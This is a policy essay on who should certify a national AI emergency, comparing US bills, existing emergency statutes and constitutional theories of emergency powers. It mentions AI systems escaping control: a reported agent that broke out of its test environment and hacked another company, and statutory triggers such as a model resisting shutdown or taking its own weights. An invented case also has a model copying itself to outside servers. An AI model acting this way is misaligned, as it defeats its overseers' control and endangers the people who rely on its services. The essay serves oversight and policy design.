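# Who should hold authority to certify a national AI emergency

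## What it means to certify an AI emergency

Certifying an AI emergency means making an official finding, with legal effect, that artificial intelligence has created an emergency. The finding usually unlocks standby powers, which a legislature has already written into statute but officials may use only after such a finding. The certifier is the person or body that makes the finding, and could be a president, the head of a government department, a panel of independent experts, a government institute that tests AI models, or the legislature itself. Some people think nobody should have the power to certify.

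US law does not define what it means to certify an AI emergency. Only the president can formally declare a national emergency, under the National Emergencies Act (NEA), the 1976 law that governs how a president declares and ends one. Senator Bernie Sanders's declaration of AI as a national emergency on the Senate floor on 2 December 2026 therefore had no legal effect, as Gioino pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). Congress has enacted no law specifically on AI emergencies, so no federal official has a statutory duty to examine the evidence and find that one exists, and no statutory standard would govern the finding.

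In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to place controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. Congress had passed no emergency law for AI that the department could have used instead. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and so suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the controls later that month.

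Several proposals would fill the gap, though none had become law by early December 2026. The most detailed are two U.S. House bills from July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In November, California published recommendations that include a state power to order an immediate shutdown, and three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the risk-management website Bureau of AI objected that such phrases are "standards of judgment, not measurements" and said it had found no account of what evidence would meet them.

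In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bills this Congress has not passed will lapse in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judge in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is not yet clear what the new majority will do about AI, and that the states may move faster.

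### Four separate jobs

An emergency power over AI involves four jobs. Detecting means noticing a danger and gathering evidence of it. Certifying means making the finding that has legal effect. Using means exercising the powers that the finding unlocks, such as ordering a company to switch a model off. Ending means withdrawing the finding, or the orders that rest on it, once the danger has passed or the finding turns out to be wrong. A legislature can give each job to a different body, although people often call all four "declaring an emergency". A body that does one job well may do another badly. For example, an engineer who can tell that a model has escaped has no special expertise in deciding whether a hospital should lose a service.

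Much of what the US government set up in 2026 is meant to detect AI emergencies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, asks companies to let the government examine powerful new models for 30 days before they give other trusted partners access. The review is voluntary and does not amount to licensing, and the Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. In October the White House added a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Neither the reviews nor the assessment would have the legal effect of a certification.

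The two House bills cover all four jobs, and they divide them as follows.

| Job | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Licensed outside auditors of the largest developers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours | Companies must report an incident to the Homeland Security Secretary within 15 days of learning of it |
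| Certifying | The Commerce Secretary makes a written finding, with reasons | The Homeland Security Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Using | The Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | The Homeland Security Secretary may order action in proportion to the incident, up to a shutdown |
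| Ending | A first order lapses within 45 days; a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding | Orders have no end date; the company may petition the Secretary within 48 hours and an appeals court within 60 days |

Under either bill, the Commerce Secretary would hold the last three jobs. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. The Secretary could issue the first order, which the FRONTIER Act calls provisional, on a preliminary determination and before any technical assessment. No second body would have to confirm that order, and the same Secretary would make it final.

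The bills differ in what the certifier must find. The Commerce Secretary would judge whether a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that it will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model evading its developer's control. That judgment is largely a forecast, whereas the Homeland Security Secretary would determine that something has already happened, for instance that a model has resisted a shutdown, caused ten deaths, or gained access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission. Past events are easier to prove, but some dangers will be far advanced before any such event occurs.

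Choosing a certifier can also exclude all others. Under the FRONTIER Act, no one in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model the act covers on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk without a finding by the Commerce Secretary.

### An invented case

The following case is fictional, and it serves to compare the candidates on one set of facts.

On a Friday evening, an AI lab reports to the government that one of its unreleased models has copied itself to servers outside the company. Experts disagree on whether anyone can contain it. Hospitals and banks use the lab's services and would lose them in a shutdown. A national election is three weeks away.

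Four questions follow. Who signs the finding, if anyone does? On what evidence? By when? And who can undo it?

A July 2026 incident makes such a case more plausible. An OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Roll Call reported that the agent ran on both OpenAI's GPT and an unreleased OpenAI model, and that the incident happened during a test of how well models could carry out complex cyberattacks.

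If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, the Commerce Secretary could have signed an order that same Friday night. The order could have covered the lab's internal use of the model, even though the model had not been publicly released. The Secretary could have skipped the usual notice to the company by stating in writing why the danger left no time for it. The order could have lasted up to 45 days, well past the election. The Secretary could have let the hospitals keep their access by limiting the order to particular users, purposes or channels of access.

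The AI Kill Switch Act fits the case less well. It applies to companies that offer the technology in question to third parties, so a lawyer for the lab could argue that it doesn't cover an unreleased model, although the department could redraw the definition by rule. The bill also excludes events during structured testing, and the lab might say that the escape began in a test. A less forthcoming lab could have waited 15 days to report anything, leaving about a week before the vote. However, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, including the hospitals and banks, when it wrote its shutdown rules, and the possible measures include moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

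Neither bill clearly covers escaped copies of the model. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the lab, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but it might not bind a company that only owns the servers the model has moved to. Shutting down the lab's own systems could therefore impose all the disruption on hospitals and banks while leaving the escaped copies running, which is partly why the experts' disagreement about containment matters so much.

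### False alarms and missed emergencies

A certifier can make two errors, certifying an emergency that doesn't exist (a false alarm) or failing to certify one that does (a missed emergency). In the invented case, a false alarm would needlessly deprive patients and bank customers of services shortly before an election. A missed emergency would let the model spread while officials waited.

Any rule that reduces false alarms tends to increase missed emergencies, and vice versa. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the harm a false alarm does, and *M* the harm that timely action would prevent in a real emergency, minus the harm the action itself does. Certifying reduces expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed emergency would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one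 in ten, so a certifier following this rule would sometimes certify an emergency they thought was probably not real.

The choice of certifier matters most when the evidence is in dispute. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of an uncontrollable spread at 5 percent and another puts it at 40 percent. If the threshold for certification is 10 percent, a certifier who trusts the first group will not sign, and one who trusts the second will. If both groups had said 90 percent, almost any competent and honest certifier would have signed.

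Certifiers may also agree on the odds but disagree about the harms. An official who thinks mainly of hospitals may judge a false alarm to be as bad as a missed emergency. The threshold for certifying then rises to 50 percent, which is higher than even the more worried experts' estimate. Technical knowledge cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns how much weight to give different people's losses, so a better-informed certifier is not necessarily a better one.

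The formula simplifies the decision. Nobody has reliable figures for an event with hardly any precedent, and the choice is rarely between a full shutdown and nothing. An order that exempted hospitals and banks, or that lapsed after a few days, would make *F* smaller and so justify action on weaker evidence. If the certifier waited until Monday, they would know more, but the copies might have spread so far that an order could no longer prevent much, which would make *M* smaller.

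The errors are also hard to learn from. If the government shuts the lab down and no disaster follows, the shutdown may have prevented one, or there may never have been a danger. A missed emergency is easier to recognize, at least when the harm is large and people can trace it, so an official who fears blame might certify too readily. But hospital outages from a shutdown would also be visible, and they would begin at once, so the same fear could just as well make the official hold back.

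### Five tests for a certifier

Five tests apply to every design: speed, technical competence, legitimacy, resistance to capture, and resistance to political misuse.

Speed is the time from the first report to a valid finding, at whatever hour the report arrives. In the invented case, it arrives after most offices have closed. An auditor who started on Friday evening and used the full 72 hours the FRONTIER Act allows for a referral would send it on Monday evening. The slowest step the law requires matters most, so a certifier who can sign in a minute may still be slow if the evidence has to go through a committee first.

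Technical competence is the ability to judge the evidence, including evidence from the lab under suspicion. This is hard when nobody outside the lab has seen the model, because the lab holds the logs and its engineers know best what the model can do. A government that had examined the model beforehand could check their account, but under Executive Order 14409 the lab did not have to submit the model. A certifier does not have to be an expert, but needs expert staff and some reason to listen to them.

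A certifier has legitimacy, or the right to decide, to the extent that the people affected have good reason to accept its decision even when they think it mistaken. The patients and depositors in the invented case could vote for a president and a legislature, but they never agreed to let a panel of computer scientists weigh their losses against a risk to everyone else. Legitimacy also depends on procedure, such as issuing a written finding with reasons that people can contest.

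Capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. The lab would want its services to stay up, and its rivals might gain if they went down, so pressure could push a certifier to miss a real emergency or declare a false one. Independence is hard to combine with technical competence, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them or hope to. The FRONTIER Act addresses this difficulty for auditors. An auditor would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report every year on threats to that independence. The Commerce Secretary, who makes the finding, would face no such requirement under the emergency section.

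Political misuse occurs when officials make or refuse to make a finding for their own advantage, often while giving a different reason. Three weeks before an election, an incumbent might certify an emergency to look decisive or to shut down a service that the opposition's campaign relies on. The incumbent might also refuse to certify one because a shutdown would frighten voters and hurt the stock market. Refusals are harder to police because they usually leave no order to challenge.

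## Theories of who decides on the exception

Constitutional theorists have long disagreed about how a government may respond to a crisis that threatens the state. According to *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies*, they usually fall into two camps. Legalists hold that every response must be lawful, and they typically want the constitution to grant limited emergency powers. Extralegalists hold that a serious crisis calls for responses outside the law. Under either view, someone has to judge whether the crisis is serious enough, and theorists also disagree about who that should be.

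### Schmitt and the sovereign

The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922; English translation by George Schwab) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception Schmitt meant a crisis in which someone holds unlimited authority and suspends the whole legal order, which is more extreme than a police measure or an emergency decree. In his account, the state survives while the law recedes.

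Schmitt argued that a legal rule needs a normal situation to apply to, so no rule can apply to chaos, and that nobody can anticipate the details of an extreme emergency or spell out what ending it will take. Officials therefore cannot tell from a rule alone whether a real emergency exists. A person has to decide, and a constitution can at most indicate who. If nobody can check that person, Schmitt concluded, that person is the sovereign, and decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it.

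Schmitt relied on the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin for the claim that a sovereign cannot share the decision on the exception. Bodin argued that if a prince had to consult a senate or the people before suspending a law, sometimes the prince would rule and sometimes the people would, which he thought contrary to all reason and law.

Germany's 1919 constitution divided the decision between the president, who declared the exception under Article 48, and the parliament, the Reichstag, which could demand at any time that it end. Schmitt regarded this as a liberal attempt to avoid the question of sovereignty. He argued that the article controlled who could invoke exceptional powers but did not limit the powers themselves. The Reichstag's check also proved weak. In July 1930 it voted to cancel a decree that President Hindenburg had issued under Article 48, and Hindenburg dissolved the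 Reichstag and reissued the decree in revised form.

Schwab records that in 1932 Schmitt saw no alternative to Hindenburg using his full powers to save the state from extremist parties. In the fall of 1933, with Hitler in office, Schmitt published a treatise that tried to give a one-party state constitutional form. His career does not refute his argument, but someone who accepts the argument has no legal standard for calling a sovereign's decision wrong.

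Schmitt's argument is weakest where it infers unlimited power from the unpredictability of emergencies. A legislature that cannot list every emergency can still forbid certain responses, set a deadline and demand reasons, much as it can forbid negligence without listing every careless act. Schmitt replied that such limits would make the question of sovereignty less significant without eliminating it. That may be true when a state is collapsing, but few emergencies come close to that. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* also disputes the argument on factual grounds, holding that even the most extreme constitutional emergency powers never leave a state entirely subject to one person's will, because institutions, laws and other constraints keep operating.

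### The Roman dictatorship

The American political theorist Clinton Rossiter thought a constitution could provide for emergencies and survive them. His main example in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) was ancient Rome. Two consuls, elected for a year, normally shared supreme power, and each could veto the other. In times of extreme danger the Senate could call for a dictator, whom a consul then named. The dictator commanded in both civil and military matters, free from any other magistrate's veto, and by custom stepped down within six months. Historical records list 88 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, twelve of them while Hannibal occupied parts of Italy (van den Berge, *Roman Dictatorship*).

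Rossiter argued that a constitution should allow a temporary concentration of power, because a government that divides power to prevent tyranny may act too slowly in a crisis. But he thought the people who will hold that power should decide neither when it begins nor when it ends, since people who stand to gain power from an emergency have a motive to find one. In his view, a constitution can settle beforehand who declares an emergency, how long it lasts and what it is for, even if it cannot describe the emergency itself.

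John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino developed this reading in *The Law of the Exception* (2004). They treat it as a defining feature of the Roman model that those who declare an emergency are separate from those who wield the powers. In *Emergency Powers* (2006) they also discuss constitutional dualism, in which a constitution has one set of rules for normal times and another for emergencies. The dictator's task was to restore the normal rules, and he had no authority to replace them. Ferejohn and Pasquino observe that established democracies now seldom invoke their constitutions' emergency provisions and instead pass ordinary statutes that delegate special powers to the executive. A legislature that passes such a statute during a crisis still judges for itself whether the powers are needed. If it instead creates a power for use in future emergencies, it may leave that judgment to the executive.

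Van den Berge, building on work by the legal historian Marc de Wilde, argues that informal restraints, rather than rules fixed beforehand, kept the Roman dictator in check, and that modern admirers have mistaken them for legal ones. The later history of the office supports this. After the war with Hannibal, the Romans appointed no dictator for 120 years. Then in 82 BC the general Sulla had himself appointed and used the power against his personal enemies. Julius Caesar had himself appointed four times, the last time in perpetuity. Machiavelli, who admired the office, argued that such men were not true dictators and that the loyalty of their armies, not the title, had made them tyrants. If so, separating the power to declare an emergency from the power to act in one protected Rome only while no general was strong enough to force his own appointment.

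The historian Benjamin Straumann defends a more legal reading. *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law*, in The New Rambler, describes his view that emergency dictatorship remained subject to constitutional law, meaning rules that governed the use of political power and were harder to change than others. The evidence for the early centuries is thin in any case. The main source, Livy, wrote largely to give readers examples of good and bad character.

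### Breaking the law openly

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross agreed with Schmitt that governments will exceed their ordinary powers in a grave crisis, but he wanted to preserve the ordinary rules. He wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and confined his argument to violent emergencies such as war and terrorism.

Gross starts from the premises that emergencies call for extraordinary responses, that constitutional arguments have never greatly restrained a government that felt it had to respond, and that emergency measures tend to become a lasting part of ordinary law. On these premises, governments will break a law that allows no exceptions and pretend they haven't, but exceptions will accumulate if the law permits them. Gross concluded that officials facing a catastrophe may have to act outside the law, but must openly admit it. The public then decides, directly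 or through its representatives, whether to punish them or ratify what they did.

Gross illustrated the model with a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. The police are holding the person who planted it and are certain that only torture will reveal where it is. He would keep the ban on torture absolute, though he expects the police would break it. They would then have to admit what they had done and face prosecution, lawsuits or dismissal. The legislature might grant them immunity, a prosecutor might decline to charge them, or a jury might refuse to convict, but none of these would necessarily make the torture legal.

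The English philosopher John Locke also argued that rulers may sometimes act against the law for the public good, but he thought the people consented to this implicitly and in advance. Gross requires explicit consent to the particular act, given afterwards.

An early American case shows how this can work. During hostilities with France, Congress authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but President Adams ordered the navy to seize ships sailing to or from them. Captain George Little seized a Danish-flagged merchant ship coming from a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court held him liable for damages because the president's order could not legalize a seizure that Congress had not authorized. Congress reimbursed him in 1807, but until then he risked having to pay the damages himself, even though he had acted in good faith on the president's order. General Andrew Jackson waited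 29 years for Congress to repay a $1,000 contempt fine, which a court imposed after he ignored a judge's order in New Orleans in 1815.

The model depends on officials fearing that the public will not forgive them. Gross argues that uncertainty about forgiveness discourages them from acting outside the law. Yet he notes that the public and the other branches usually rally behind the executive in an emergency, and that the US government almost always pays when its officials lose lawsuits over constitutional violations. If forgiveness is nearly certain, fear will deter few officials. Officials also have little reason to admit that they broke the law. Thomas Jefferson admitted that the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 went beyond the Constitution, but he did so in a private letter. Since Lincoln, presidents have claimed that the Constitution already gives them the powers they need.

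### Keeping emergencies within the law

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argues in *The Constitution of Law* that officials can respond to an emergency within the law. He distinguishes rule by law, under which officials need only a statute that authorizes what they do, from the rule of law, under which they must also respect legal principles such as the protection of liberty. He argues that these principles are part of the law even when a statute grants sweeping powers, and that judges can apply them in a crisis if the legislature and the executive cooperate. So an emergency changes the facts to which the law applies but does not suspend the law. He adds that American academics who proposed new arrangements after September 2001 ended up supporting Schmitt's position. This criticism fits Gross's model, which leaves officials outside the law when the danger is greatest.

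The British case of *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942) raised the question of whether an official who certifies a danger must justify that judgment to anyone else. A wartime regulation allowed a minister to detain anyone whom he had "reasonable cause to believe" to be of hostile origins or associations. Most of the judges in the House of Lords held that the minister's own belief was enough, which made him the only judge of the danger. Lord Atkin, the only dissenter, held that a court could examine whether the cause was reasonable.

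About two decades later, South Africa's highest court followed the majority's reasoning in a case about Albie Sachs, whom the police had detained for interrogation under a law that allowed 90 days without trial. Two lower-court judges had ruled that denying Sachs reading material would punish an unconvicted man. The higher court overruled them because the law's purpose was to induce detainees to talk. Dyzenhaus argues that the ruling encouraged the security forces to believe they could torture people with impunity. The detention law was due to expire after twelve months unless the state president renewed it, but later statutes allowed indefinite detention.

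Such cases are the main problem for the premise that judges can apply legal principles in a crisis. Dyzenhaus calls the judicial record "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous" and concedes that judges make matters worse when they describe a mere statutory warrant as the rule of law. He blames the mistaken theory that the legislature is the only source of legal norms, and he points to dissenters such as Atkin as proof that judges have better options. But anyone designing an emergency power also needs to know what judges will probably do, and the majorities are better evidence of that than the dissents.

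### Deferring to the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule accept much of the same record and think the judges were right. Posner (2013) explains in *Deference to the Executive* that in ordinary times the executive needs the legislature to pass laws and provide money, and the courts to approve imprisoning people. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) defend the accommodation view, that constitutional rules should relax in an emergency, against the strict view, that courts should enforce them as usual.

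In *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule argue that Congress and the courts should largely defer to the executive in emergencies, and that courts should uphold any emergency measure that has a rational basis. Their argument rests on a comparison of institutions, which the law blog post *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?* summarizes. They argue that the executive can act faster than Congress or the courts and, on average, makes better national security decisions. When it errs, there is on average little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve matters. This argument can hold even if executives often err, as long as judges, who have less information and little time, would introduce at least as many errors as they corrected.

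*Accommodating Emergencies* sets out two harms that critics say deferential judges overlook. Aggressive emergency measures may damage institutions long after the emergency ends, and fear may lead to bad policy while it lasts. Posner and Vermeule (2004) replied to one critic, Mark Tushnet, that wide support for tighter security can be reasonable, since people who learn that an attack is more likely than they had thought may sensibly accept less liberty. That is a fair answer to the charge of panic, but it does less to address the worry about lasting damage, of which the South African detention laws are an example.

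The premise that the executive is more competent also assumes that it is trying to get the answer right. Officials with better information than anyone else are also better able to mislead others. *Manufactured Emergencies* therefore recommends that courts stop deferring whenever there is reason to believe officials are lying about an emergency or have grossly exaggerated it, and that judges review the facts behind the emergency claim. Constraints may improve even an honest executive's decisions. The legal scholar Stephen Holmes has argued that executives who follow rules in a crisis make better choices than those who can act as they please.

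Posner and Vermeule's doubts about judges and legislators can also be challenged empirically. *The Bound Executive* (2021) uses evidence from the 2020 pandemic to test the common belief that checks and balances effectively disappear in a crisis. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* explains Vermeule's argument that American administrative law is already "Schmittian" because legal exceptions let federal agencies escape normal procedures and meaningful review in emergencies. If he is right, the law has created much of the executive's freedom, and a legislature could narrow it.

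### Where the theories part

The theories differ on whether a legislature can define emergencies in advance and whether the person who certifies an emergency should be someone other than the person who uses the powers.

| Theory | Can the law define emergencies beforehand? | Should certifier and user be different people? |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitt | No; it can only name who acts | No |
| Rossiter; Ferejohn and Pasquino | It can fix the procedure, though not the event | Yes |
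| Gross | No, and it should not try to write in exceptions | The same official judges the danger and acts; the public judges the official afterwards |
| Dyzenhaus | General principles apply even to events nobody foresaw | Not necessarily, but courts must be able to test the grounds |
| Posner and Vermeule | Only loosely; the executive needs discretion | No |

None of these theories depends on a complete list of emergencies, so their disagreement about definition is only about whether anything short of a complete list can bind an official. Schmitt granted that a constitution can name who acts. If so, it can also set a deadline and name a second body that must agree. Whoever commands the troops might ignore both requirements, but that person might ignore any other law too. Who may apply a definition also matters more than its wording. In *Liversidge*, the phrase "reasonable cause" restrained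 the minister only if somebody else could decide what was reasonable.

Constitutional drafters have not agreed on an answer. In *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*, Horváth (2025) compared forty constitutions and found that many regulate emergencies in varying detail, while others contain a few vague references or almost nothing. This variation suggests that countries can write detailed rules if they want to, but it does not show whether countries with such rules handle emergencies better.

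The main reason to separate the certifier of an emergency from the user of emergency powers is that someone who gains power by certifying has a motive to raise a false alarm. Separation is less useful against honest mistakes, since a senate and a dictator who read the same false report will both be wrong. It also takes time. Bodin's complaint that divided authority is incoherent is a weaker objection, because governments divide other decisions without collapsing. Separation works only if the certifier is independent of the user, as the careers of Sulla and Hindenburg show.

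Gross's model avoids the delay by placing the second judgment after the act, but this means the public can judge only what has already been done. A legislature can also divide the decision over time, as in the law professor Bruce Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority each time an emergency is renewed. Separation is therefore most valuable where the temptation to abuse the powers is strong and the second body can act quickly.

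These theorists were not writing about AI, so their choices of certifier here are partly inferred. Schmitt would choose the president. In practice, so would Posner and Vermeule, though they might also accept a department head who answers to the president. Rossiter, Ferejohn and Pasquino would want Congress or another separate body to certify the emergency before the executive used emergency powers. Dyzenhaus could accept any official named in a statute, as long as courts could review the finding. Gross would have no certifier. An official who lacked the legal power to shut down a dangerous model would do it anyway, admit it, and ask Congress or the voters for forgiveness.

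## The president as certifier under existing US law

Current US law lets the president alone find that a national emergency exists, which is close to what Posner and Vermeule would recommend. The Constitution does not require this. It has no general emergency clause, and in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, traces the president's emergency powers mainly to statutes. She explains that existing law may be inadequate in a crisis and Congress cannot always respond quickly enough, so it gives the president extra powers until the danger passes or it has time to act. Congress could therefore grant those powers on different terms or make them depend on someone else's finding.

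### Declaring an emergency, step by step

The president declares a national emergency by signing a proclamation or executive order. Under 50 USC 1621, the president must send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Congress does not vote on it, and no adviser, agency or court has to agree.

The president must then specify which laws will be used, either in the declaration or in an executive order sent to Congress and published in the Federal Register. Under Section 1631 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, officials cannot use any standby power until the president does so. A declaration can therefore activate only powers that Congress has already enacted. In 2025 President Trump said he would declare an emergency to keep control of the Washington, D.C. police past the 30-day legal limit, but Goitein found no standby power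 that would have let him do so.

Under 50 U.S.C. § 1622, a national emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. Renewal requires no new evidence. In September 2026 Trump continued the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). The president can end an emergency at any time, but Congress can end one early only by a resolution that the president may veto.

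### An undefined word

The NEA does not define "emergency". A Brennan Center essay, *Emergency Powers*, describes the president's discretion as nearly total, because a declaration does not have to meet any substantive criteria. In *The Constitution and Emergencies*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Canaparo and Larkin (2023) point out that the word ordinarily means an unforeseen situation that calls for immediate action. Presidents have not kept to that meaning. When President Obama declared an emergency over Venezuela in 2015 to impose sanctions, his officials quickly assured the public that Venezuela posed no danger to the United States.

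Under the National Emergencies Act, a president could declare an AI emergency without showing that a model had escaped, resisted a shutdown or hurt anyone. According to Gioino, Senator Sanders's speech rested partly on the possible loss of millions of jobs, and a president could declare an emergency on the same ground. Some of the statutes that a declaration makes available set their own conditions, so the practical limits on an AI emergency depend on which statute the president names.

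Goitein counts 137 standby provisions that an emergency declaration can unlock. *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* (Healy 2024), testimony for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that they range from military deployment to agriculture and that presidents had apparently never used nearly 70 percent of them by 2024. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) notes that nearly 100 have no meaningful condition except the declaration itself. Some standby powers also become available if Congress declares the emergency, so even now the president is not the only possible certifier in every case.

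Congress passed the NEA to make declared emergencies rarer. Four were in force in 1976, the oldest dating from 1933, and the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency had concluded that the government no longer needed to operate under emergency conditions. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, 47 of them issued or renewed within the previous year. The status of several others is unclear because no president formally ended or continued them. Trump declared another on 26 August, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

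No title on the Brennan Center's list of declared national emergencies mentions AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI appears only as an amendment to a 2015 emergency about malicious cyber activity, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 2015 emergency remains in force, so a president might be able to use it to act against some AI threats without certifying a new emergency.

### What a declaration would unlock against an AI company

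Three statutes come closest to giving the president the power to order a US company to stop running a dangerous model, but none clearly does.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president block transactions and freeze assets after declaring a national emergency. By the count Healy gave the Senate, presidents had used it in 69 of the 78 emergencies they had declared since 1977. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* requires the threat to be "unusual and extraordinary" and to come "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. A model that a US lab built and lost control of does not obviously fit. The president might argue that the threat became foreign once copies reached servers abroad, or that a foreign government had helped the model escape.

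The government can use IEEPA against US citizens. In November 2001 it did so against Garad Jama, a naturalized citizen who ran a money-wiring business in Minneapolis. Federal agents sealed his office and froze his business and personal accounts, leaving him unable to pay rent or buy groceries. The government cleared him for lack of evidence after nine months and a lawsuit. The case shows how quickly the government can use IEEPA to shut down a domestic business on a mistaken finding. But officials had accused Jama of links to terrorism abroad, and an AI lab might have no comparable foreign connection.

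IEEPA is better suited to cutting off a company's foreign customers. It covers dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest, and the Treasury Department already uses it to block the supply of certain cloud services to Russia, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. An order against foreign users could still affect Americans, as the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models did.

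IEEPA's Berman Amendment bars controls on "informational materials", which include books and films. The Harvard Law Review essay describes an AI model and its outputs as arguably informational, and a company challenging the June controls has made the same argument in court. The Treasury could reply that its exemption covers materials that already exist, whereas a model writes each answer when a user asks for it. That reply seems reasonable for a chat service but weaker for finished weights that anyone can download.

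IEEPA allows the government to seize property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only if the property belongs to a foreign enemy, so it would not let officials take custody of a US lab's servers. The Supreme Court also held in February 2026 that the law does not authorize tariffs.

People sometimes call **Section 706 of the Communications Act** an internet "kill switch". The statute sets different conditions for radio and for wires, though JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes its powers as available in wartime or a national emergency. Under the 2010 edition of the U.S. Code, a national emergency is enough for the president to control certain radio stations and devices. A later subsection requires the president to proclaim a "state or threat of war involving the United States" before closing or taking over wire communication facilities, which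 would plausibly include internet cables and the equipment attached to them. The U.S. Congress report on the bill that created the wire power also describes it as a power for war or threat of war.

A president could use the wire power against a US company, because it applies to facilities regardless of who owns them. It would be a crude way to stop a model, because closing a large data center's connections would cut off every other customer there. An ordinary NEA declaration about AI would not be enough to invoke it. The president would have to find a threat of war, which would be hard to defend if an accident at a US lab caused the emergency.

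The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 clearly applies to domestic companies, and its main powers need no emergency declaration. It lets a president make companies fill government orders before other customers' orders when national defense requires it. Biden's 2023 order also used the act to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. A president could use the same powers to get information from a lab or to give a hospital network priority for replacement computing services.

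The act is much less useful for stopping a model, because Congress wrote it to increase production. A president might try to use its power to allocate scarce resources to keep computing capacity away from a model, but that would be a novel reading. A declaration matters mainly for government investment, because it lets the president waive limits on directing money to domestic industry. Diamond notes that the declaration is the only condition for the waiver. Trump obtained the waiver through the energy emergency he declared in January 2025. A president could use it to fund defenses against a dangerous AI model, but not to shut the model down.

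### Acting without a declaration

The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models rested on export law, which requires no emergency declaration. The export route was also procedurally simpler, because the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter, for which the Treasury has no direct equivalent under IEEPA.

The president can also influence developers without certifying an emergency. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that Executive Order 14409, the June order on voluntary reviews of new models, rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. By October the administration had a further, unpublished framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result de facto licensing of models.

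A president who acts without declaring an emergency also avoids the NEA's few safeguards. The president need not notify Congress under the act, name a standby power in the Federal Register or renew anything after a year. Tightening the rules only for declarations could therefore push presidents toward less visible methods.

### The case for one elected certifier

A president can sign an emergency declaration at any hour without waiting for a committee. Congress can also move fast when it agrees, and Canaparo and Larkin cite its declaration of war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor. But by their account, it took 14 days to authorize military force after the attacks of September 2001. An AI model that copies itself over the internet could spread widely in much less time. Canaparo and Larkin want to limit presidential emergencies, yet they accept that sometimes only the president can mobilize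 the country's resources quickly enough.

Voters would also know whom to hold responsible if the president certified the emergency. Members of a panel can blame one another for a bad finding, and most voters could not name them. A department head is easier to identify, but the president can usually fire department heads, so a president who wanted a particular finding could press for it or appoint someone else. Making the president the certifier gives formal responsibility to the person who may already control the result.

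Some of the evidence may be secret. Intelligence agencies might know that a foreign government had stolen the lab's model, or that a similar model had escaped in another country. The president can see all of this and decide how much to make public. Outside experts would need security clearances, and even then an agency might hesitate to show them its sources.

The president also commands the agencies that would have to act. Containing an escaped model could require the FBI to search servers, the State Department to ask other governments for help, the Treasury to block payments, and health officials to keep hospitals running. No department head can give orders to all of them. If someone outside the executive branch certified the emergency, a president who disagreed might respond slowly, and the certification would achieve little.

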